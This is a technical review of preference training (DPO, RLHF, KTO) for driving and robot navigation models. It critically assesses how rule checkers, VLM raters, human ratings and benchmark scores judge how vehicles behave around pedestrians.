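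For robots, filtering out similar pairs conflicts with the remedy for credit assignment. Two trajectories that match until the last half second show exactly where the mistake lies, but the filter would remove such a similar pair. The experiments used text, so they don't establish how movement tokens behave. A trainer who wants to keep close pairs can add an imitation term, which rewards the policy for giving the preferred trajectory a high probability, regardless of the rejected one's probability. Logging the preferred trajectory's probability during training takes almost no extra compute and would reveal the problem early.

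### Continuous movement and the missing likelihood

These calculations assume that the trainer can compute the probability of a behaviour. This is easy for movement tokens and easier still for the control networks of Gong and colleagues. Those networks predict a single best action and model the real action as that prediction plus noise of fixed size, so the log-probability is the negative squared distance between the predicted and real actions, apart from constants.

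The probability distribution of such a simple policy has only one peak. If half the recordings pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, its best single guess is a path straight at her. Diffusion and flow generators can represent both options, which is a main reason to use them for movement, but calculating their probabilities takes a lot of computation. To get the exact probability of a path from a flow model, the trainer must run the model backwards and measure at each step how much it stretches or squeezes the space around the path. For a path of 50 points in two dimensions, this takes about 100 extra passes through the network per step. The calculation must be done for both behaviours in the pair, under both the policy and the reference model. Random sampling can estimate the same quantity with less computation, but the estimate is noisy. Exact probabilities are even harder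 to calculate for a standard diffusion model, because many different sequences of noise can lead to the same path.

The common substitute is the error that these models minimise in ordinary training. The trainer adds noise to a known path and asks the model to predict the direction back. A small error suggests that the path is probable, so the log-ratio in DPO becomes

$$\Delta(y) \approx -c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert v_\theta - u \rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}} - u \rVert^2\Big]$$

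where $u$ is the correct direction, $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the predictions of the policy and the reference model, $c$ is a constant, and the average runs over different amounts and samples of noise. This is cheap, but it is an approximation, and the exact link between DPO and the RLHF objective no longer holds. It also has its own version of likelihood displacement. The loss can fall because the model has become worse at reconstructing the rejected path, with no improvement on the preferred one, and since the same network generates both, the damage may spread to movements that were fine.

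RLHF can avoid computing the probability of the finished path. If the generator adds a little randomness at every refinement step, each step has a simple probability, and reinforcement learning can adjust those steps instead. The trainer then needs a reward model and a steady supply of new attempts, neither of which DPO requires.

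## Tests of what the model says it would do

The easiest way to test a language-model agent is to show it a situation or describe one, then read what it proposes. Nothing moves, so a wrong answer can't hurt anyone, and a program can score thousands of answers overnight. Researchers have done this with driving plans, advice to pavement robots and simulated housework. In these studies, the preferences usually come from a program that ranks the answers, or from someone spoiling a good answer to make a bad one. They rarely come from a person comparing two behaviours.

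### A model checker as the rater

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, trained Llama2-7B, a text-only language model, to write the steps of driving tasks such as "turn right at the traffic light". They call their method direct preference optimisation via automated feedback, or DPO-AF. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes several lists of steps for the same task.
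2. A second query rewrites each list in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has ten facts that the car can observe, such as "car from left" or "pedestrian in front", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser turns the rewritten list into a *finite-state controller*, which has one state for each step and conditions for moving between them. For example, the controller may stay in a "check for pedestrians" state until the right side is clear, then turn right.
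4. A *model checker*, a program that examines every possible sequence of events, combines the controller with a model of the junction in which lights change and cars and pedestrians come and go. For each of 15 traffic rules, it either proves that the controller always obeys the rule or returns a sequence of events that breaks it.
5. Of any two answers to the same task, the one that meets more rules becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair.

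Ten answers to one task give up to 45 pairs, so producing the data takes very little work once somebody has written the rules and the junction models. Yang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 pairs, and the share of rules that the model's plans met rose from 60% to above 90%, or from about 9 rules to about 14. It also rose on driving tasks left out of the training data. They expected some overfitting to driving vocabulary and accepted it because the model was only used for driving.

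### The right turn

Before fine-tuning, the model's plan for the right turn was to watch the light, move forward on green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right, and turn if it was safe. The model checker found a sequence of events in which this plan fails. Just after the car has looked left and started checking for pedestrians, the light turns red and another car arrives from the left. The controller never repeats its check to the left, so it turns into the other car's path. The plan the model wrote after fine-tuning checks for the car and the pedestrian in a single step, and it meets all 15 rules.

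Yang and colleagues argue that a person reading the plan would hardly have noticed this case. They are probably right, and this is an advantage of using a model checker as the rater. A person may accept "look left, then check for pedestrians" as a sensible order, while the checker tests every moment at which a car could appear.

But the rewriting is partly at fault. The model's own last step was to turn "if it is safe", which the second query narrowed to turning if there is no pedestrian on the right. A human driver told to turn if it was safe would look left again. DPO-AF therefore also trains the model to write steps that keep their meaning when rewritten, which Yang and colleagues state as one of its aims. Some of the rise from 60% may reflect clearer wording rather than safer driving decisions.

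### What the 15 rules reward

The preprint, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), lists all 15 rules in temporal logic, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later time". Three of them mention pedestrians:

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box(\text{pedestrian} \to \Diamond\,\text{stop})$ | Whenever there is a pedestrian, eventually stop |
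| 5 | $\Box(\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right} \to \neg\,\text{turn right})$ | Never turn right while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right |
| 14 | $\Box(\text{go straight} \to \neg\,\text{pedestrian in front})$ | Never go straight while a pedestrian is in front |

Rule 1 is far too weak to make a car yield to pedestrians, because it only requires the car to stop eventually. A car that drives past a pedestrian at full speed and stops at a red light a kilometre later satisfies it. The rule for stop signs has the same flaw. Rules 5 and 14 are much stricter, because they forbid an action while the person is there. However, no rule forbids a left turn across a pedestrian.

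The appendix gives an example of what this omission can do. Before fine-tuning, the model's plan for a left turn at a light with a turn signal was to wait for green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. The controller's code also stops for pedestrians on either side. The plan failed rule 12, which forbids turning left without a green turn signal while other cars are near, perhaps because the signal can change while the car waits. After fine-tuning, the plan was to stop if the turn signal isn't green and to turn if it is. The new controller doesn't check for oncoming cars or pedestrians, yet it meets all 15 rules. It can meet rule 1 simply because the signal will turn red again at some point.

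In this example, a plan with fewer checks for people got the higher score. The model checker applied the rules correctly, but the rules left out a basic driving precaution. DPO then trained the model on labels that reflected this omission.

Counting rules causes a separate problem because every rule has the same weight. If the light keeps changing and a pedestrian can appear in front of the car, a plan that goes straight on green regardless of who is in front, and stops otherwise, breaks only rule 14 and meets the other 14. A car that never moves breaks rules 7, 10 and 13, which require it to set off eventually, and meets the other 12. The plan that drives at the pedestrian would therefore be labelled as the better one. The stationary car would also score 80%, well above the 60% that the model achieved before fine-tuning, partly because six of the rules restrict only turns and any plan without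 a turn meets them automatically.

Both problems have fairly simple fixes. The trainer could add a rule against turning left while a pedestrian is on the left. The ranking could compare plans on the pedestrian rules first and count the other rules only when plans tie on those. Neither change requires a human rater, but both require someone to decide which rules matter most. A plain count makes that decision implicitly by giving every rule equal weight.

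### Checks on the trained planner

Yang and colleagues also ran the controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded sequences of observations and actions, then calculated how often these sequences satisfied each of the first five rules. All five percentages rose after fine-tuning. This is useful evidence that the improvement does not depend on the simplified junction models, but it is not independent evidence of safety, because the test applies the same rules that produced the labels. The five rules also did not include Rule 14, the strictest one for a pedestrian ahead. The observations came from the simulator's own records, so the test did not require detecting pedestrians through a camera. Collisions or closest distances would have been better measures. The researchers cite similar object-detection accuracy on simulated and real images to argue that the controllers would transfer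 to real roads.

A later comparison suggests that much of the gain may not require preference training. *LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the first, tested DPO-AF against methods that change only the prompt. On driving plans for a wheeled robot, DPO-AF met 97.8% of the rules, compared with 80.0% for putting worked examples in the prompt and 95.0% for combining the examples with automatic rewriting of the prompt. The fine-tuned model did worse on plans for other robots, scoring 0.90 on outdoor navigation, 0.63 on indoor delivery and 0.75 on a robot arm. Worked examples scored 0.83 on indoor delivery and 0.80 on the robot arm. These tests used 20 tasks per robot.

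The 97.8% figure is hard to interpret. The description of the experiment gives 15 rules, but a later table lists three as the default and repeats the same headline score for the prompt-rewriting method. With ten rules, that method's score falls from 0.86 to 0.71. The comparison also keeps the "eventually stop" rule and translates it into English as always stopping after a pedestrian is observed, which makes it sound stricter than it is.

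Researchers have since used machine-checked preferences for other kinds of plans. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model translates a task description into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and an automatic planner supplies all the DPO labels. The labels favour descriptions that the planner can solve and that lead to plans of similar quality to a reference solution. Like the traffic rules, these labels cover only what somebody wrote down, so if the PDDL description omits a pedestrian, the planner can find a route that scores well but hits her.

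### Sentences about a camera image

*E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model responds to the specific scene in front of a robot, whereas driving plans describe a junction in general. The model, also called E-SocialNav, is a small VLM with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. It receives an image from first-person video of a pavement or corridor and the question "What should the robot do?", and replies with a sentence.

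The dataset has 325 human-annotated samples, 265 for training and 60 for testing. In the supervised stage, the researchers trained only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model. In the DPO stage, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the language model. The preferred answer in each pair is the human annotation, and the rejected answer is the same annotation with some facts changed. In one pair, the instruction to the robot changes from "stop and wait for a clear path" to "continue straight".

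The researchers counted how often the model's action exactly matched the annotated one:

| Model | Exact matches out of 60 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no fine-tuning | 25 | 0.417 |
| E-SocialNav, supervised stage only | 26 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 27 | 0.450 |
| Social-LLaVA, a fine-tuned 7B model | 29 | 0.483 |
| E-SocialNav after DPO | 33 | 0.550 |

The model did slightly worse than GPT-4o before DPO and better after it, with under an hour of total training on four graphics processors. That is promising for a model small enough to run on a robot, but DPO raised its score by only seven images, from 26 to 33 out of 60. With so few test images, a score of 26 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 32% to 56%, and a score of 33 with about 42% to 67%.

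Both versions were tested on the same images, so the strength of the evidence for the seven-answer difference depends on how many answers DPO corrected and how many it spoiled, which the total scores don't show. If DPO corrected seven and spoiled none, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If it corrected 12 and spoiled five, the figure is about 14%.

The comparison also can't show that the preferences caused the gain. During DPO, the model trained for five more epochs on the human answers and updated weights that had been frozen in the supervised stage. A fair control would give the same adapter five epochs of ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers alone. The closest run trained the adapter together with the connecting layers in the supervised stage and scored only 24 out of 60. This is some evidence that the extra trainable weights don't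 explain the gain, but it does not test the effect of additional training after the supervised stage.

### A loss without a reference model

The DPO loss printed in *E-SocialNav* differs from the standard one:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The printed loss omits the reference model. On the worked pair from earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.744 instead of 0.693 because "stop" is initially the less likely answer. The standard loss rewards any shift towards "stop" relative to the reference model, whereas the printed loss rewards making "stop" more likely than "continue", regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

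This could help on a test of exact matches, since such a test usually scores the model's most likely answer. But the loss contains nothing that keeps the model near its supervised version, so the formula that predicts a yielding rate from the raters' agreement and $\beta$ no longer applies. Sentence length also starts to matter, because a long sentence has a lower total probability than a short one. A pair with a long preferred answer and a short rejected one can therefore have a high loss even if the model already favours the right action. If the code includes a reference model and the formula for the loss merely omits it, these concerns don't apply.

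### When "stop" is the wrong answer

In one failure shown by Xiao and colleagues, the annotated action is to turn left slowly, but the model's output is to stop. They connect this to a conservative bias common in human annotation. Exact-match accuracy counts this error the same as continuing when the annotated action is to stop, although an unnecessary stop delays the robot by a few seconds and a missed stop might cause an injury. For the crossing, the important number is how many of the 27 errors after DPO were missed stops, which cannot be determined from the overall accuracy of 0.550.

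The way the rejected answers were made adds to the problem. In another pair, the preferred answer is to continue at moderate speed and the rejected one is to stop and wait. Stopping is a nuisance if the path is clear, but it might be just as good as continuing if someone is approaching from the side. The pair would then train the robot against a safe action only because the annotator wrote down a different one. A human rater comparing the two answers could have called them equal, but an edited answer is always labelled worse.

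Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MAction-SocialNav* that stopping and going around are both acceptable in many scenes, so a single correct answer penalises a model for choosing the other one. Two people annotated 789 samples, giving each a ranked list drawn from six actions. They removed actions that would cause a collision or leave the drivable area, then ranked the rest first by how comfortable a distance they kept from people and second by faster progress. They included stopping only when it was necessary or as a fallback.

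Their model, a 2-billion-parameter VLM, learned to write the ranked list through supervised training, so its results are not evidence about DPO or RLHF. The results also depend heavily on the scoring method. The model's top choice was among the acceptable actions in 60 of 79 test scenes, compared with 45 for Claude and 32 for GPT-4o. However, every action on its list was acceptable in only 47 scenes, and in only 6 of the 21 scenes the researchers classed as difficult. A controller that used the model's second choice whenever the first was blocked would fairly often take an unacceptable action.

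Ranked lists could also provide better preference pairs. If the annotators accept "stop" and "move forward" but not "turn left", a trainer can pair each acceptable action with "turn left" but not with the other acceptable action. DPO would then have no pairs that teach the model to avoid stopping. The rule that stopping is only a fallback would need care, because converting the full ranking into pairs would teach the model to stop only as a last resort.

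### Rewarding similar sentences

Another alternative to requiring exact matches is to give partial credit for similar wording. *SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, using the same 325 images and the same-sized split as *E-SocialNav*. The VLM writes eight answers for each image, and a program rewards each answer according to its BERTScore against the human annotation. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and combines the similarities into one number. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

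Reinforcement learning did better than DPO on all the measures reported, and DPO made almost no difference. On one measure of sentence similarity, the model scored 0.523 without preference training, 0.527 with DPO and 0.551 with reinforcement learning. On BERTScore the figures were 0.476, 0.472 and 0.506, but reinforcement learning had optimized BERTScore directly, so some improvement was to be expected. The weak result for DPO is a reason for caution about the larger gain in E-SocialNav, which uses the same language model and image encoder, although the two training procedures differ in several ways.

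Similarity is also a poor measure of a physical decision. "Turn slightly left" and "turn slightly right" differ by one word, and a method that compares words by how people use them will probably rate "left" and "right" as close. But the robot would end up on opposite sides of the pedestrian. *SocialNav-MoE* does not report exact-action accuracy, so its gains in similarity can't be converted into a number of better decisions. Its scores can't safely be compared with those in *E-SocialNav*, because GPT-4o has identical BERTScores in both papers but scores 0.376 in one and 0.651 in the other on another similarity measure.

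### Good reasoning followed by a bad action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they name an action, and preference training can make the two inconsistent. *TCPO* (Jiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model in ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent has to find, clean, heat or move objects. At each step the model writes its thoughts and then names an action, which should come from a list of permitted ones. The preferences come from the simulator. An attempt scores 50 times its success rate, minus 1 if the action was not on the list, and the higher-scoring of two attempts is preferred.

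The researchers found that, in an ordinary run, the model often wrote plausible reasoning and then an invalid action unrelated to it. Their method, thought-centric preference optimisation (TCPO), focuses the preference training on the thoughts and gives more weight to those that lead reliably to their action. It also penalises changes in how the model gets from a thought to an action, on the assumption that the original model already did this well.

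The model trained with TCPO completed 26.7% of the household tasks, compared with 18.8% for standard DPO and 20.0% for reinforcement learning with PPO. Using only the weighting or only the penalty gave about 23%, so both parts seem to help. The score doesn't account for harm, so an agent that succeeded while leaving a knife within a child's reach would still win its comparison.

The result is a reason not to judge an agent by its explanation. If an agent controlling a robot at a crossing writes "a pedestrian is about to cross, so I should wait" but gives the command "continue", a rater may approve of the answer without noticing the command. Trainers should score the command that the controller will receive, and check separately whether the reasoning matches it.

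### From a correct sentence to a correct movement

Even when the model's reasoning and command are both to stop, the robot still has to stop in time and in the right place, and the model's answer specifies neither. E-SocialNav produces about 2.4 answers a second on its developers' hardware. Including the time taken to produce an answer, a robot moving at walking pace and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. The test counts "stop" as correct whether the pedestrian is three metres ahead or one, but at one metre the robot reaches her before it stops.

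The robot also has to stay stopped. A test image requires one answer, but a five-second crossing requires about 12 correct answers in a row at this speed. If each answer were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 12 would be right only 54% of the time. Errors on neighbouring frames probably occur together, so the true figure could be much higher, but none of these image tests measures it.

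The formal proofs have the same limit. Yang and colleagues state that their verification assumes every action succeeds, so a car that chooses to stop is treated as stopping immediately, with no braking distance. Wang and colleagues likewise describe their model as a high-level decision-maker that needs a conventional motion planner beneath it, and they leave measuring collision rates and distances to pedestrians for future work.

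A correct sentence is evidence that the model chose a suitable kind of behaviour for the scene as described or photographed. It is weak evidence that the robot would avoid contact, and almost no evidence of whether the pedestrian would feel able to cross. A wrong sentence is more informative, because if a model writes "continue" while someone is stepping off the kerb, the layers below it have to overrule the command to keep that person safe. Written tests are therefore a good way to reject a model before it gets near a robot, provided they count missed stops separately from unnecessary ones.

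## Experiments on recorded driving scenes

A proposed path contains the distances and speeds that a written answer leaves out. To test a driving model's paths, researchers give it the first few seconds of a recorded scene and ask where the car should go over the next four or five seconds. In this open-loop test, no car follows the path, and the other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the model proposes.

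The simplest score is *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between the proposed path and the path the car took. It counts any departure from the recorded path as an error, regardless of direction. If the driver stopped half a metre before a crossing, stopping a metre earlier and stopping a metre later count as equally wrong, although the later stop leaves the car on the crossing. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection about emergency braking, where going further than the human driver can cause a crash and stopping earlier tends to be safe.

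Other tests apply rules. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, gives each path a Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, TTC is time to collision, and C is comfort. Each term runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A collision can reduce the score to zero, but a near miss lowers it much less. A path that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100, the same as a path on which the car stays safely in place.

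### Human ratings in the Waymo dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset that adds human ratings. It has 4,021 driving segments of situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. "Pedestrians", one of the three largest of its 11 scenario types, includes people who are hard to see as they cross and people who behave unexpectedly near the car.

The ratings come from a three-step process:

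1. A trained rater watches the clip and marks the moment when the critical event is visible and the car has started to respond.
2. A motion model generates up to 64 paths from that moment, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three of these, including at least one good one, and scores each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points each for faults in safety, legality and reaction time, and 1 each for unnecessary braking and inefficient progress. Raters can take off extra points when a path has several faults. Read literally, these rules give 8 points to a path whose only fault is a near miss, the same as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. None of the five criteria covers how a pedestrian would experience the car. A path could lose a point for excessive caution if the car brakes early to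 reassure the pedestrian.

The *rater feedback score* (RFS) compares a model's path with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. If the model's path is close enough to a rated path, it receives that path's score $s$. Otherwise the score falls quickly with distance:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

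Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances along and across the direction of travel, and the two $\tau$ values are the tolerances. The software uses only the best match of the three, averages the results at the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

The tolerances grow with speed. For a car that starts at 8 metres per second, the lengthwise tolerances are about 3.4 metres at 3 seconds and 6.1 metres at 5 seconds. Suppose the best-rated path scores 10 and stops two metres before a crossing within three seconds. A path that stops three metres further on, with the front of the car a metre into the crossing, also scores 10. The RFS can therefore distinguish stopping from driving through, but not stopping before the pedestrian from stopping where she is walking. Because of the floor, a path that would hit her and a harmless path unlike any of the rated ones can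 also both receive 4.

Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA, all tested on this dataset, are VLAs that build on the Qwen2.5 model and write their paths as text. Poutine used the RFS as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. HMVLM had no reinforcement learning and scored 7.74, while AutoVLA used ADE in its reward and scored 7.56. Poutine's training is close to RLHF on a language-model agent, except that a formula, rather than a learned reward model, turns the human ratings into rewards. The three systems also differ in their training data and prompts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the reward.

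### VL-DPO: a vision-language model as the rater

Human ratings of this kind take a lot of work to collect. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), from Waymo and Carnegie Mellon, tested whether a VLM could supply the preferences instead. The model being trained was a motion model, which predicts tokens one after another, as a language model does, but each token stands for a small change in position. Its inputs are the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. Because it outputs tokens, it can be trained with standard DPO.

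1. The pretrained motion model proposes 12 paths for the next five seconds.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its weights frozen, receives recent images from the front cameras, an overhead drawing of each path, the car's speed and its route.
3. The VLM describes the scene, the important objects, their likely movements and the risks, and then picks one path.
4. The chosen path becomes the winner in 11 preference pairs, one against each of the other paths.

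This procedure cannot mark two paths as equally good. If both slow down for a pedestrian and differ by a few centimetres, one is still labelled the loser. Such close pairs carry the greatest risk of likelihood displacement.

The researchers used 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for validation. A higher RFS is better, and a lower ADE is better:

| Training | RFS | ADE over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
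| Pretraining only | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| DPO on the VLM's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the path people rated highest | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| The same imitation, plus DPO on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| The same imitation, plus DPO on the VLM's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The headline results, an 11.94% rise in RFS and a 10.01% fall in ADE, compare the bottom row with the top one. But the best model also learned by imitating human-rated paths, which accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87-point gain in RFS. Adding the VLM's choices contributed the other 0.32. Without any human-rated paths, DPO on the VLM's choices raised RFS by only 0.15 and made ADE about a fifth worse. A second table in the paper lists a different ADE for the pretrained model, 3.11 metres. If that value is correct, the improvement in ADE is 7.6% rather than 10.01%.

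It is also unclear which ratings the imitation stage used. The public dataset has ratings only for its validation scenes. *VL-DPO* describes the ratings in its evaluation as held out, so Waymo may have more ratings that it hasn't released.

DPO on the VLM's choices produced a higher RFS than DPO on human ratings, but a worse ADE. The higher RFS does not show that the VLM is the better judge. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues note that human ratings gave at most three pairs per scene, while the VLM gave 11. The VLM also chose among the motion model's own proposals, whereas the human ratings covered paths from elsewhere. A fairer comparison would use the same paths and the same number of pairs. Another useful control would be to pick the winner at random from the 12 paths, which would show how much of the gain depends on the VLM's judgement.

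*VL-DPO* does not report how often the VLM and human raters chose the same path. The closest evidence is the average RFS, which was 7.30 for the VLM's choices and 7.23 for the paths to which the motion model gave the highest probability, a very small advantage on a scale from 4 to 10. The VLM's choices were clearly closer to the path people rated highest, with an ADE of 2.95 metres compared with 3.19 for the motion model's paths.

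The paper's one pedestrian example shows a jaywalker who has almost finished crossing. The earlier models drive cautiously, and the fine-tuned model makes faster progress. A good driver may well do the same, but the example shows the fine-tuned model yielding less.

### How well vision-language models judge driving

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) directly measured agreement between a VLM and a person. They built 5,730 pairs from NAVSIM, each containing the path a human drove and an alternative from a fixed library. In these scenes, the rule-based score often seemed to misjudge human driving, for example by penalising a driver who moved slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle.

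The main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. For training, the researchers assumed the human path was better when the choice was between lane keeping and progress. GPT-5, which had matched the author's labels 82% of the time, labelled the pairs that differed only in progress. After fine-tuning on both sets of training labels, the VLM agreed with the author on 76.0% of the test pairs.

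The author had preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs. A judge that could recognise the human path and always chose it would therefore agree with the author 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the fine-tuned VLM. The VLM wasn't told which path was human, so its result is better than this comparison suggests. But part of its agreement may come from recognising human-looking paths without weighing the situation. Preference training on labels chosen that way would be close to ordinary imitation. Because there was only one annotator, the test also can't show whether two people would agree at a rate near 76%.

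Newer models can do much worse when they judge one clip at a time. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels of "reasonable" or "unreasonable" for 33,577 two-second clips of real driving. It then measured how often a judge gave a reasonable clip a higher score than an unreasonable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Gemini 3.1 scored 57%, GPT-5.4 scored 49%, and an extended version of PDMS scored 58%. GPT-5.4's simple accuracy was higher, at 76.7%, but answering "reasonable" every time would have matched it, because 76.7% of the test clips were reasonable.

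These clips were unusually hard because Sun and colleagues searched for human driving that scored badly on the rules. Scoring one clip is also a different task from choosing among 12 drawn paths. The results therefore don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose badly in *VL-DPO*, but they make the missing agreement rate a more serious gap.

The method in *DriveJudge* reached 79% with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The vision-language model (VLM) decides which rules matter in the scene, and ordinary code measures distances and checks for collisions. This division seems sensible for a crossing, where a VLM may recognise that someone at the kerb is about to step out, but code can measure a 1.5-metre gap far more reliably.

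### Labels from a scoring program

Shang and colleagues used no human or VLM raters. Their policy, which is not a language model, takes camera and lidar data and assigns a probability to each of 8,192 fixed paths. The initial training gives each path a target probability proportional to

$$\text{similarity}^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}$$

where similarity falls exponentially with distance from the human driver's path. The small exponent makes safety and progress matter much more than imitation. Halving a path's PDMS lowers its target as much as moving the path about 7 units further from the human one, on a distance measure that combines all its points.

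For the DPO stage, the policy samples 1,024 paths. The winner is the path with the highest combined label, and the loser is the path closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 30 out of 100. At a crossing, the winner might stop before the pedestrian, while the loser might follow almost the same line but brake too late. Such pairs address the weakness of ADE by teaching the policy that a small deviation can be dangerous.

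However, the threshold excludes most near misses. A comfortable path that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check scores 58, so it can't be used as a rejected path. The rejected paths will mainly be ones that collide or leave the drivable area.

| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO with the lowest-scoring path as loser | 89.3 |
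| Both, then DPO with a human-like but unsafe path as loser | 90.0 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |

Adding rule-based scores to imitation gained 6.3 points, and DPO then added another 1.2. More than half of the DPO gain came from choosing better rejected examples, which is good evidence that how the pairs are built matters. The collision term rose from 97.9 to 98.5, closing more than a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Progress also rose slightly, so the policy didn't improve its safety scores just by stopping more often.

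Because PDMS determines both the preference labels and the test score, the test can't reveal dangers that PDMS misses. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed composite score can't capture every risk. They also ran the policy in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the policy's actions affect the scene. It completed 30.6% of routes successfully, against 30.0% for the best earlier system in their comparison. The comparison did not include their own policy without DPO, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the preference training.

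*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes EMPlan, a camera-based motion model fine-tuned without preference pairs. EMPlan starts from 256 fixed paths and adjusts them to the scene. A program takes the quarter of candidate paths closest to the human driver's and sorts them into desirable, undesirable and intermediate groups. Its reward again combines human similarity with the terms of PDMS. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) then raises the probability of each desirable path and lowers that of each undesirable one, using the intermediate group as a reference point. This uses many more candidates than a single pair per scene.

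Fine-tuning raised EMPlan's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. But every fine-tuned version in the ablations combined KTO with direct training on the program's scores or rewards, so the preference labels may account for most of the 1.3-point gain or very little of it.

### Human comparisons and aggressive driving

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a diffusion-based motion model fine-tuned to drive more aggressively. The researchers used interventions by human drivers to help find scenes where driving style mattered. They collected 4,489 clips of aggressive driving and used reinforcement learning to reward paths that resembled the human driver's. Despite the paper's title, this stage is nearer to imitation than to RLHF from comparisons, because the reward measures closeness to a demonstration. People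 did compare paths in the evaluation.

Five professional annotators then compared paths from the original and fine-tuned models on 199 clips, without knowing which model had produced which. They chose the path that better matched the requested style, or called the two equal. The fine-tuned model was better or equal in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for a version that learned from the same clips by supervised training. Ties count in a model's favour, so two identical models would each score 100%. Annotators preferred the original model about a quarter of the time, but the 75% combines ties with cases where they preferred the fine-tuned one. The researchers had also picked clips on which the original model departed noticeably from the aggressive style.

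In one example, the original model follows behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists, while the fine-tuned model moves into the opposite lane to pass them. In another, the fine-tuned model passes a vulnerable road user at a higher speed. Under the annotators' instructions, these were the better answers. Fine-tuning can evidently make a car yield less if the trainers ask for that.

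Li and colleagues state that their method preserves safety constraints, and they report a PDMS of 94.0. That score comes from a test of the underlying path generator, using a version trained without LiAuto's own driving data. It does not measure the safety of the aggressive model, which they evaluated on distance errors, path variety and annotators' judgements of style.

### Pedestrians who can't react

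*VL-DPO*, *DriveDPO*, TrajHF and EMPlan don't report a separate score for scenes with pedestrians, and *DriveCritic* groups its pairs by lane keeping and progress. An average can easily hide a change in yielding. If one scene in seven involved a pedestrian, a drop of one RFS point in those scenes would lower the overall score by only 0.14, less than half the gain from the VLM's choices in *VL-DPO*. The Waymo dataset already tags each scene by type, so a separate pedestrian score would need no new labels. The only evidence so far comes from illustrations. Shang and colleagues show their policy responding more cautiously to a pedestrian after DPO, while the examples from *VL-DPO* and TrajHF show less caution.

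Even a separate score would have a problem, because the right answer can depend on what the recorded driver did. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb, the recorded driver doesn't stop, and she stays there for the rest of the clip. If the model proposes stopping for her, she still doesn't cross, so the stop looks like lost progress. Under PDMS, stopping might score about 58 and driving on close to 100.

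Now suppose that the recorded driver stopped and the pedestrian crossed. If the model proposes driving on, its path runs into her recorded position and scores 0, although a real pedestrian might have seen the car coming and stepped back. The two scenes may look identical at the moment of decision, yet the scoring program would give them opposite labels. Pairs built from such scores partly train the policy to copy the recorded driver's decision on whether to yield.

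Waymo's raters face the same difficulty, because they judge each path against the recorded movements of everyone else. The VLM in *VL-DPO* receives only past and present images, so its labels avoid this problem, but the ratings used to test the finished model do not. A recorded pedestrian also can't hesitate if the car approaches too fast, or set off once it has clearly slowed down. Recordings therefore provide no evidence on whether the way a model yields makes people feel able to cross.

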